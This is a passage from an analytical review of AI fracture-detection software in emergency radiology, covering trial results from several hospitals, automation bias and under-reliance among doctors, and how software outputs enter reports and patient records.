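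This would not have taken an enormous amount of work. The published totals imply that the software also raised 31 false alarms in February that the radiologists did not. Adding the 57 real fractures gives 88 flags that were not in the radiologists' reports, or about seven a day, and roughly two in three were correct. A real reviewer would misjudge some of them, but recognising even half of the 57 fractures would have raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 90% to about 95%.

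The radiologists seem to have made little use of this opportunity. Fractures that only the software found made up 10.1% of the total both in November, when the radiologists could not see its output, and in February, when they could. The share should have fallen if they had often accepted correct flags. Gurabi and colleagues did not record who opened the output, so nobody knows whether the radiologists overlooked these boxes or saw and rejected them. Requiring every radiologist to open the output would help if they had overlooked the boxes, but would do little if they had rejected them.

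The calculation depends on the reference standard, which came from a single musculoskeletal radiologist who worked without clinical information. If a fracture was too faint for both the software and the reporting radiologists to detect, this expert may well have missed it too, leaving it out of the 567. Even if the software and the radiologists had made their errors independently, they would be expected to share about four misses in February, and the Nijmegen records suggest that readers' errors tend to overlap. The table's count of zero shared misses is therefore probably too low.

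The radiologist and the software are known to have missed the same fracture once, though the article does not give the period in which this happened. The patient was a 41-year-old woman with persistent wrist pain after an injury at home, and a small piece had broken off her triquetrum. A rule for settling disagreements between the radiologist and the software would not have helped her, since both missed the fracture.

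The two periods also involved different patients. The software's own sensitivity rose from 87.8% in November to 93.5% in February, which Gurabi and colleagues take as a sign that it became more effective in routine use. But connecting a trained network to a hospital's archive does not make it find more fractures. It is more likely that the February fractures were easier to see. If so, the radiologists should have done better in February even without help, and the benefit of access may have been smaller than it appears.

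### Corrections the next morning

A hospital may care less about sensitivity than about how many patients it treats wrongly or has to call back. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, which covered children and teenagers who came to the emergency department of Leipzig's university hospital in the evening or at night. Surgical residents with between three months and four years of experience read the X-rays and decided on treatment. The next day, at least two specialist radiologists reviewed the images in a case conference with other doctors. Software should help most in this kind of setting, because the first readers are junior and a specialist sees the image only after treatment has begun.

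The hospital switched Milvue's software on every second day for six months. Of 405 children examined without it, 35 (8.6%) needed a correction the next day, compared with 15 of 262 (5.7%) examined with it. The *risk ratio*, the risk with the software divided by the risk without it, was 0.66, or about a third fewer corrections. The margin of error runs from 0.37 to 1.19, so the software might have done anything from preventing about 54 corrections per 1,000 children to causing about 16 more.

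Relevant changes of treatment were rarer. Eight children needed one after a visit without the software, and one child after a visit with it. This difference could also be due to chance, but it is in the same direction. The residents were no more confident with the software, consulted a senior colleague about as often, and kept the children in the department just as long.

Alternating days is a fairly good way to make the two groups similar, because whether a child is injured on an even or odd day is a matter of chance. But server and network failures took the software offline on about 16 days, and the researchers counted the children from those days in the group without it. Only 44% of eligible patients took part, because families had to give consent during an emergency visit. The doctors also knew whether the software was on.

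Deffaa and colleagues question whether a larger trial would be worth the effort, because the effect was so small. But a fall from 8.6% to 5.7% would matter to a hospital that treats thousands of children, and a trial with about 1,200 children in each group would have a good chance of detecting it. A few hospitals could probably run such a trial together, since Leipzig alone had 1,515 eligible patients in six months.

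The Milan hospital in *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* had much less room for improvement. It specialises in orthopaedics, and a qualified orthopaedist with at least five years of trauma experience reads the X-rays at night because no radiologist is there. Recalls were only slightly rarer after the hospital introduced BoneView (p = 0.42, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 42% of the time). The orthopaedists missed 16 fractures that led to a recall in the five months before and 13 in the five months after. Treatment changed for nine patients before and seven after, and none of them needed an operation that the first doctor had not planned.

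Recalls were so rare that the study had little chance of detecting a reduction. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.22% to 0.18% would require about 175,000 patients in each period, which at the hospital's current numbers means roughly five years before the software and five years after. The result is therefore not evidence that the software is useless, but it does show that any reduction in recalls at such a hospital would affect very few people.

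Recalls also depend on how well someone checks the images the next morning. In Milan, the radiologist doing this check could see the software's marks once the hospital had introduced it. The marks may have helped the radiologist find more of the orthopaedists' errors, which would raise the number of recalls and hide any improvement in the diagnoses made at night. Or a negative result from the software may have led both doctors to miss the same fracture, so that the patient was never recalled and the statistics looked better than they should. The two periods compared also fell in different seasons, autumn and early winter versus late winter and spring, so the mix of injuries may have differed.

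### Time and workflow

Manufacturers and health services often promise that the software will save radiologists time. In reader studies it usually saves seconds per case, with a range of 2.6 to 51 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite. The early BoneView study found a saving of 6.3 seconds per case, which would add up to ten and a half minutes over 100 X-rays. Radiologists may lose that time again if they have to open a second image or think about a false alarm.

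The most detailed account comes from Vestre Viken, a group of four Norwegian hospitals that serves about 470,000 people and began using BoneView in 2023. The hospitals expected radiologists to read images faster, but they did not, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* (2024). Researchers who followed the project for five years reached the same conclusion in the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*. Their evidence included more than 80 interviews, according to slides published by Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate. A 36% reduction in interpretation time, as Aragón claims, would therefore be surprising.

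Patients did benefit, because the hospitals changed what happens after the X-ray. A radiographer takes the image and sends it to the software, which returns a result in about a minute. Patients with a negative result go home unless the emergency doctor asks for a further consultation, and those with a positive result wait for one. Of 35,000 patients, 8,500 went home directly after a negative result, which saved them 250 days of waiting in total, or about 42 minutes each. The emergency departments also needed 6,000 fewer consultations with a doctor.

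Vestre Viken saves time by letting some patients leave on the basis of the software's negative result, before a doctor has read their X-rays. In Leipzig, a resident still had to read every X-ray before the family could leave, which may explain why the children there waited as long as before. If 99.6% of Vestre Viken's negative results were correct, the figure that Aragón reports for its own software, about 34 of the 8,500 patients would have gone home with an abnormality that the software missed. At 99%, there would be 85. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report how many such patients there were, which makes it hard to weigh the shorter wait against the risk.

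A radiologist may still find the fracture afterwards. SiV, another Norwegian hospital trust that uses BoneView, requires a radiologist to report every examination the software has analysed, according to its guideline *Akutt røntgenundersøkelse. Arbeidsflyt og pasientlogistikk med kunstig intelligens* (2026). This protects the patient in the following days, but it comes after the decision to send them home.

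The Norwegian figures also need some caution because Vestre Viken did not introduce the software as a study. Antonopoulos reports in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America that its staff measured the effects in retrospect. The hospitals had each handled patients in their own way, and they standardised their procedures when the software was introduced. Some of the shorter waits might have come from the new procedures alone. In principle, a hospital could let trained radiographers send patients home without any software, though it might find this harder to justify.

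The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research found that imaging departments did most of the work and bore most of the cost, while emergency departments and patients gained the most. A radiology department that buys the software to relieve its staff may therefore be disappointed, even if the hospital as a whole is better off. The manufacturer's documents did not convince the clinicians, who wanted the software tested on their own images first.

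### The Oxford trials

Researchers in Oxford have tried to answer this question, first with stored X-rays and then with patients. The first study is complete. *FRACT-AI* (2024), its entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies, describes a plan for 18 readers to interpret 500 X-rays with and without BoneView, at least a month apart. The readers came from six professions, including emergency nurses and physiotherapists, who make many initial readings but appear in few other studies. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, paid for the study.

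The registry added a summary of the results in January 2026, but it lists no peer-reviewed article on them. It gives the final number of readers as 16, whereas the summary, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, lists 18. Half of the 500 X-rays showed an abnormality, so even the full results will have the same limits as other reader studies.

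The second study, SAMURAI-fracture, measures what happens to patients. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* and call it the world's first randomised trial to measure the clinical and economic effects of fracture software in emergency care. Over six months, emergency departments and minor injury units in four National Health Service trusts around Oxford switch the RBfracture software on one month and off the next. The trusts form three groups, each randomly assigned to start with the software on or off. The researchers aim to include 45,000 patients.

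Because the conditions alternate by month, each hospital serves as its own comparison, and seasonal changes in injuries affect both conditions. However, a doctor may learn from the boxes in one month and read better in the next, when the software is off, which would make the software look less useful than it is. The researchers plan to estimate any such carry-over effect, but with only three groups the estimate may be imprecise.

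The trial's main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary contact with the health service because of a wrong diagnosis. A patient counts if the hospital missed a fracture and had to telephone or see them again, or if it sent them to a fracture clinic when they had no fracture. The trial can therefore detect harm from false alarms as well as from missed fractures, which a study of recalls such as the one in Milan could not do properly. The researchers expect a rate of 5.5% without the software and designed the trial to detect a fall to 4.0%, which would spare one patient in 67 an unnecessary contact.

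The researchers will judge the emergency staff's diagnoses against the final radiology report, but the people who write these reports can see the software's output. The same problem arose in Milan, but here it could affect the comparison every month. No independent expert will settle disagreements. The researchers defend this design because it reflects ordinary practice, which is reasonable for a trial of the whole pathway but makes the trial less suitable for measuring diagnostic accuracy.

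Radiobotics, which makes RBfracture, funds the trial, according to ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026). The trial's sponsor, Oxford University Hospitals (2025), says the trial is also supported by SBRI Healthcare, a publicly funded programme linked to NHS England. SBRI Healthcare lists an award of £491,712 for RBfracture. The protocol includes Radiobotics among its authors' institutions. The researchers registered the main outcome before recruitment began, and the statistician who analyses the data will not know in which months the software was on. Both precautions limit how far anyone could shape the result afterwards.

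Recruitment began in January 2026 and was to last six months at each hospital, with 30 days of follow-up for each patient. The registered completion date is 31 December 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early October.

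## Automation bias: when doctors follow the software into error

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement. Because of it, a doctor can look at an X-ray, sign the report and still repeat the software's mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes two forms. In a *commission error*, the doctor accepts a wrong output, for example by putting a healthy ankle in a boot because the software drew a box around a harmless extra bone. In an *omission error*, the doctor overlooks something the software did not flag, such as a hairline scaphoid fracture on an X-ray the software marked as negative.

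In experiments, wrong software outputs mislead even experienced doctors, but estimates of how often this happens vary widely depending on how researchers count it. Most of the experiments used mammograms, and evidence from bone X-rays is limited.

### Other reasons for agreeing with a wrong output

Relying on software can be reasonable even when it leads to an error. In Budapest, about two in three of the flags that only the software raised were correct. A radiologist who looked at each of these flags, could not decide, and accepted the software's answer would usually be right but would accept some false alarms. Automation bias is a fault in how the doctor reaches a conclusion, so a wrong conclusion alone does not prove it. The clearest sign is that the doctor had the evidence to reject the output and did not use it.

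Anchoring overlaps with automation bias when a doctor sees the software's answer first and stays close to it. But a doctor who has already formed an impression may cling to that instead and reject a correct box.

Researchers can measure how far advice moves a judgement with the *weight of advice*. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the weight is

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

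If a doctor puts the chance of a fracture at 20%, the software shows 80%, and the doctor settles on 50%, the doctor has moved 30 of the 60 points towards the software's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved 54% of the way towards an AI estimate of cancer risk. The weight doesn't measure whether the advice was good, since moving halfway towards a wrong answer gives the same score as moving halfway towards a correct one.

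A doctor who makes the same error as the software might have made it without the software. If a fracture is almost invisible, both may miss it independently, so their agreement is not evidence that the software influenced the doctor.

### Why an unaided baseline is needed

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung tissue cases twice, once with software and once without, at least four weeks apart. This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it.

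The software's answer was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of these (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the software. Only the other 12 were changes from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Without the unaided session for comparison, the 77.5% figure would look like severe automation bias.

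Even some of these 12 may be due to chance, because people who read the same slide twice do not always reach the same answer. The pathologists also went from correct to incorrect in 20 other cases without adopting a wrong answer from the software.

The 12 changes can look trivial or serious depending on what they are compared with. The last row of the table is derived from the published counts. The pathologists were wrong unaided in at least 81 of the 120 cases, so at most 39 correct diagnoses could have become wrong.

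| Changes from correct to incorrect, compared with | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assisted diagnoses | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Diagnoses where the software was wrong | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Diagnoses that matched a wrong output | 12 of 93 | 13% |
| Wrong outputs where the pathologist was right unaided | 12 of at most 39 | At least 31% |

The figure of 0.2% is low mainly because the software was rarely wrong in this trial. The last row is more useful for predicting the effect of less accurate software, because it estimates how often a wrong output leads a doctor to misdiagnose a patient they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

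Other studies use different denominators, so their rates are hard to compare. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image sections, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. They report that wrong advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of about 7%, and cite an earlier review that found 6% to 11% in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

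### What the mammography experiments found

Doctors worked with automated marks on mammograms long before the current software. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane recalls that *computer-aided detection* spread widely in the United States and insurers paid for it, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) summarise some of this research in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a paper mainly about AI agents. They cite a large study by Fenton and colleagues that found an AUC of 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it, and an experiment in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided.

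*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with an AI system. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

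Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the software's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. For very experienced radiologists, they were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even this group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not compare the results with unaided reading, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy about as much as wrong ones lowered it. If they would have rated only 25% correctly, nearly all of the gap between their results with correct and wrong suggestions came from the improvement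 with correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use every day.

A more recent British experiment did include an unaided baseline. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software from Lunit. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software.

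In the 14 cases where the software raised a false alarm, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas automation bias would be expected to lower it. The software's scores may explain the rise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so when the software showed three marks with scores between 10% and 35%, perhaps because they took the low scores as reassurance.

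But the readers always did the assisted session second, and may have become more reluctant to call a case suspicious. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, so it may explain part of the 32-point fall. The software was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the software missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. This fits the idea that a reassuring result makes people search less, but the difference is small, and Pesapane goes too far in saying that it explains the mechanism. Another eye-tracking study, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, found that radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and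 detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at unmarked areas is therefore not always harmful, though it is when the software has missed the cancer.

### Evidence from bone X-rays

Most reader studies of fracture software report only averages over all images, and these averages hide what happens when the software is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a 2026 review, notes that studies in the field do not always measure automation bias directly.

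*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did separate the software's correct outputs from its wrong ones. The 94 participants were radiographers and radiography students, not doctors. In an online survey, each interpreted three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first decided alone whether there was an abnormality. Then they saw a *heatmap*, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the software, and finally the software's result with a confidence percentage. The researchers deliberately used software that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

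| Group | Software's verdict | Accuracy before any output | Accuracy after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Correct | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | Correct | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Wrong verdicts reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points among students and 4 among radiographers, much less than the fall that Taib and colleagues measured. Only nine examinations had a wrong verdict, and the declines were not statistically significant. The participants' unaided accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance, and many of them viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone. The declines were in the expected direction, but they are a poor guide to how a radiologist at a proper workstation would behave.

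In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, three residents diagnosed children with and without AI. The software led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%, or about one new error for every three corrections. Because these percentages are of all patients, they do not show how often the residents followed the software when it was wrong. Among the children with brittle bones, Pauling and colleagues likewise found that when radiologists changed their reading to match the software, they were mostly right to do so.

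Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show that such counts depend heavily on the reference standard. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint. Each student did this once alone and once with software, in random order, 28 days apart. In the assisted session, students had to record their own answer before seeing the software's. The researchers chose the X-rays from a public collection so that, according to the collection's labels, the software was wrong on 15 of the 50.

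Measured against those labels, the students changed 184 wrong answers to correct ones and 59 correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the output. They ended up agreeing with a wrong output in about 400 decisions, so they had switched from a correct answer in at most 15% of these. This is close to the 13% among the pathologists.

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays again and found 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the students made 61 corrections and 40 new errors, a much less favourable ratio. Three X-rays had the public label "healthy", but the software and the new panel both found osteoarthritis in them. Students agreed with the software on these three in 101 decisions, which count as wrongly accepting its advice under the old labels but rightly accepting it under the new ones. The panel members often disagreed about the exact grade, so it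 is not certain that their labels are better.

Fracture studies have the same problem. If a radiologist's report omits a real fracture and a doctor accepts the software's box around it, a study that treats the report as correct will count the doctor's correct decision as automation bias.

### What carries over from mammography

The effect probably differs in size between mammography and bone X-rays. A screening mammogram usually comes from a woman without symptoms, whereas an emergency doctor can press on the wrist and ask how the patient fell, which gives the doctor independent evidence against a wrong output. Fracture software also marks a specific spot, which is easier to check than a category for the whole image. But people with little training make many of the initial readings at night, when a radiologist may not be available to correct them.

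Omission errors seem more likely than commission errors to carry over, because a negative result gives the doctor no particular spot to check.

The next table is an invented example with 200 fractures, of which the software marks 180. It assumes that a negative result from the software makes the doctor miss 40% of the fractures that the software missed but the doctor would have found alone. This figure lies between the minimum of 31% in the lung trial and the relative fall of about 45% in the British mammography experiment.

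| | Doctor alone finds | Doctor with software finds |
|---|---|---|
| 180 fractures the software marks | 160 | 170 |
| 20 fractures the software misses | 10 | 6 |
| All 200 fractures | 170 (85%) | 176 (88%) |

The software helps on balance, but a study that reported only the last row, a gain of three percentage points, would leave out that ten patients gained a diagnosis and four others lost one. A hospital that knows about those four can try to prevent such losses while keeping the benefit to the ten.

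### When doctors reject correct output

The opposite failure, often called under-reliance, can cause more errors than automation bias. In the lung trial, the software's answer was correct in 97.7% of the assisted diagnoses, but the pathologists' final accuracy was 91.7%. The published figures imply that they reached a wrong diagnosis roughly 350 times when the software was right, compared with 93 times when they agreed with its wrong answer. They would have done better by accepting every answer, but they could not have known this beforehand, and doing so would be a bad policy with less accurate software.

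A large Swedish screening trial found signs of under-reliance on software in routine work. Lunit's software read mammograms from about 55,000 women as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, doctors recalled 4.6% of women for further tests when only the software flagged the mammogram, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist did. They recalled 38.6% when one radiologist and the software flagged it, and 57.2% when both radiologists did. Doctors therefore gave less weight to a flag from the software than to one from a colleague, even though DOTmed reports that the software identified cancer at a higher rate.

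Recall rates alone cannot show that the doctors were wrong to discount the software, because that depends on how many of the women had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists in the trial seemed to agree too readily with some false flags and not readily enough with some correct ones. The same group of doctors can evidently make both errors, so a hospital cannot correct both just by telling staff to trust the software more or less.

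For fractures, the Budapest study suggests that when using the software is optional, under-reliance, or not opening the output at all, may be a bigger problem among trained radiologists than over-reliance. The students in the knee experiment often made both errors. By the original labels, they ended up agreeing with about 52% of the wrong outputs and rejecting about 27% of the correct ones.

### Which doctors are most at risk

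Inexperienced readers follow wrong outputs more often. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on MRI scans, and the software raised false alarms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 19. In the radiography experiment, students said they had changed their minds after 32.7% of the software's verdicts, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

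But the software can still reduce the best readers' accuracy the most. Roy and colleagues report that Povyakalo and colleagues found computer-aided detection raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal images, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

These findings are compatible, because a reader can only lose a diagnosis that they would have made. For the lesions that the software misses,

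$$\text{share lost} = \text{share found unaided} \times \text{share of those given up}$$

An expert can lose more diagnoses to automation bias than a beginner, even if the beginner follows the software more readily. Suppose an expert working alone would find 70 of every 100 fractures that the software misses, but drops 20% of those findings after seeing a negative result. The expert loses 14 diagnoses. A beginner who would find only 20 and drops half of them loses 10. The experienced screening readers in the British experiment may be an example, since they found 71% of the missed cancers on their own and so had many correct findings to abandon.

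Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the software, while those who felt more confident during the assisted session relied on it more. A doctor's confidence after seeing the output may therefore come from the output itself.

Personality seems a poor predictor of who will be misled. In the knee experiment, extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the original labels, but the association disappeared when the researchers used the radiologists' grades instead.

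### Possible remedies

Many specialists recommend that doctors read the image before opening the software's output. Pesapane calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring, but it is incomplete. Students in the knee experiment and participants in the radiography experiment all decided before seeing the output, and some still switched to wrong answers. Neither experiment compared this order with showing the output from the start.

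In a Milan experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms for which researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Automation bias, measured when radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, occurred in 36.1% of the altered cases. Anchoring, measured separately, came to 33.9%, according to a summary of *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Anchoring here presumably covers decisions that radiologists revised after seeing the advice. If that reading is correct, this indirect comparison suggests that deciding first made little difference.

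*Showing the software's confidence* is one of Dratsch's suggestions, RSNA reported. It may help doctors dismiss low-confidence false alarms, as the low scores in the British experiment perhaps did, but it makes confident errors harder to reject. In the radiography experiment, the software misjudged one abnormal X-ray with 99.3% confidence. Scores also can't prevent omission errors, because the software draws no box around a fracture it misses. Doctors may misread the scores too. In the knee experiment, 0% meant that the software was undecided, but students could easily have thought it meant that the answer was certainly wrong.

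The evidence on explanations conflicts. In Milan, heatmaps roughly halved both kinds of bias, to about 17%. But the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three conditions, so practice may have contributed. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original analysis, the radiologists may have noticed that the two didn't match. When the software makes a real error, the recommendation and the heatmap come from the same faulty calculation, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

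In the radiography experiment, heatmaps seemed to do harm. Participants' accuracy on abnormal examinations fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% after they saw the software's verdict. As Pesapane points out, a heatmap shows which areas of the image the software relied on but not why, and it can make a wrong result more convincing.

A hospital could also mix test cases with deliberately wrong software suggestions into the routine work. The experiments with altered suggestions show that such cases can measure automation bias, but not that they reduce it. Measuring an individual doctor's bias would take many cases. If a doctor followed the software in 4 of 12 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The hospital would also need to use archived images, or reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

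*Training* has wide support but little direct evidence here. People trust software less after seeing it perform poorly. In the radiography experiment, students' average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. But a doctor who trusts the software less may also reject more of its correct results. A study of a training course would have to show that participants became better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, which is harder than lowering their trust.

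Telling doctors the software's error rate seems to do little on its own. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Changing the stated source of the advice may not help either. Roy and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Doctors can't tell from a general error rate which result to doubt. It would probably be more useful for them to know that a product finds only about half of talus fractures, as in the Danish hospitals, because they could then search that bone with particular care.

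Manufacturers could also *lower the threshold* so that the software misses less. The British researchers favour this because their readers were fairly good at dismissing false alarms but poor at finding what the software had missed. The drawback is slower reading, as the median time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Emergency staff might also be worse than experienced screening readers at recognising the extra false alarms.

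### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects a decision while the software is in use. Loss of skill would show up when the software is unavailable, such as during a network failure, or when it misses a fracture that the doctor would once have found. None of the fracture studies described so far tested whether a year of using the software made doctors worse at reading images without it.

Guo et al. and Baltay et al. both checked whether the order of the sessions changed the effect of the software, and neither group found a significant carry-over. These short experiments offer only limited reassurance, because a few hours of use followed by a break of several weeks is very different from relying on software during every shift.

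Trainees may face a greater risk than specialists because they have yet to acquire the skill. AuntMinnie reported that the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the British mammography experiment, called for particular care in preparing residents and for research into how automation bias affects learning. In Nijmegen, the miss rate fell during the years when emergency physicians regularly reviewed their own misses. If software marks a fracture before a trainee has searched for it, the trainee never finds out whether they would have missed it. A mark that appears after the search could give the trainee immediate feedback, which busy senior colleagues rarely have time to provide.

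To find out which effect is stronger, a hospital could have its doctors read a set of archived X-rays before it installs the software, and a comparable set every few months afterwards, always without the software's help. Because doctors also improve with experience, it would need to compare their results with those of doctors who took the same tests at a hospital without the software. A beginner whose accuracy stayed the same for a year might have improved without the software.

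## Who controls the final report

The radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it. Control over its content depends on the radiologist being able to do five things: see the original image before the software's output, reject that output, write the conclusion, delay signing, and correct a signed report. Ordinary hospital systems allow all five in principle, though some of these steps help little once the patient has gone home. The software's output can also reach the patient's record or the treating staff before anyone has decided that it should.

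### What the radiologist can do

Fracture software often returns a *secondary capture*, a copy of the X-ray with the boxes drawn permanently into it. The original stays in the archive, so a radiologist can look at it before opening the copy. In its draft workflow guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists accepts such copies for now but prefers formats that store the marks as a separate layer, which the radiologist can switch on and off.

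Switching off the boxes may not be enough, because the same draft proposes that the worklist, where studies wait for a report, have a field for the abnormalities the software found that radiologists can sort by. A radiologist who opens a study listed under "fracture" already knows the software's result. A hospital that wants an independent first look would have to hide this field too, at least from the trainees the draft is meant to protect.

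The software can also determine when the radiologist starts. Since the first edition of its guidance, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), the Royal College of Radiologists has required the analysis to be finished before a person begins reading. In the new draft, a study joins the worklist when a message confirms that the analysis is complete. If the software stalled, as the Taipei rib detector did for 14 days, studies would not reach the list unless the hospital had arranged a workaround.

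A radiologist can easily reject the AI's box around a suspected fracture by writing a report that mentions no fracture. But the rejection itself may not be recorded, and the box stays on the stored copy of the image. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) summarises a statement led by Adrian Brady, president of the European Society of Radiology, which recommends systems that let radiologists modify AI results and store the results with their feedback.

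The radiologist still writes the conclusion when the software only draws boxes around suspected lesions, but software that drafts the report shows the radiologist a conclusion before they have formed their own.

A radiologist who is unsure can leave the report unsigned while waiting for a CT scan or a call from the emergency department. This delays the report but usually not the treatment. NICE, which advises the British health service, recommends a definitive report before an injured patient goes home, but clinical experts cited in *The technologies*, a chapter of its guidance on fracture software, say the delay is days to weeks in practice. Other patients also wait while a radiologist hesitates. Samir Abboud, who heads emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, says in Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, "There's hundreds of patients waiting for our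 read."

A radiologist can normally correct a signed report by attaching an *addendum*, a dated note that leaves the original version in place. Other people may already have read the original. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which a signed report goes to the hospital's information system in real time, and patients can open it in an app or at a self-service terminal. Someone therefore still has to tell the patient and the treating doctor about any correction.

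### How an output enters the record without a decision

Novak and colleagues describe how annotated images appear beside the originals in the ordinary picture archive at the hospitals in the SAMURAI-fracture trial around Oxford. No doctor approves the annotated copies first. Under the Royal College's draft, the software would also send its findings as text to the system that manages requests and reports, so the word "fracture" could be recorded in a hospital database before anyone had looked at the X-ray.

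AI text can also enter the report through a template. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a system at Northwestern Medicine that drafts reports for all plain X-rays. The draft appears within seconds of the examination as filled-in fields in a report template. Radiologists choose whether to open the template, but once they do, any field they leave unchanged becomes part of the report they sign. In the DeepSeek-based system, radiologists have to copy the draft and paste it into their reporting program, which is more deliberate but brings in the whole text at once.

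Emergency staff can also copy the AI's output into the patient's notes. If the software draws no box on a wrist X-ray and a doctor then writes "no fracture", the entry appears under the doctor's name with no sign that it came partly from software. A radiologist who reads the notes before reporting might mistake the entry for an independent opinion and be reassured by it.

The American College of Radiology asks hospitals to decide whether AI outputs go into the patient's record directly or only after review by a qualified user. For fracture software, reviewing first would remove much of the benefit, because the emergency doctor needs the result before the radiologist is available. A hospital could instead label the output in the record as unreviewed and replace the label when the radiologist signs. Later readers could then see which outputs a radiologist had checked, though the label would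 not prevent errors before the review.

### Whether to keep a rejected output

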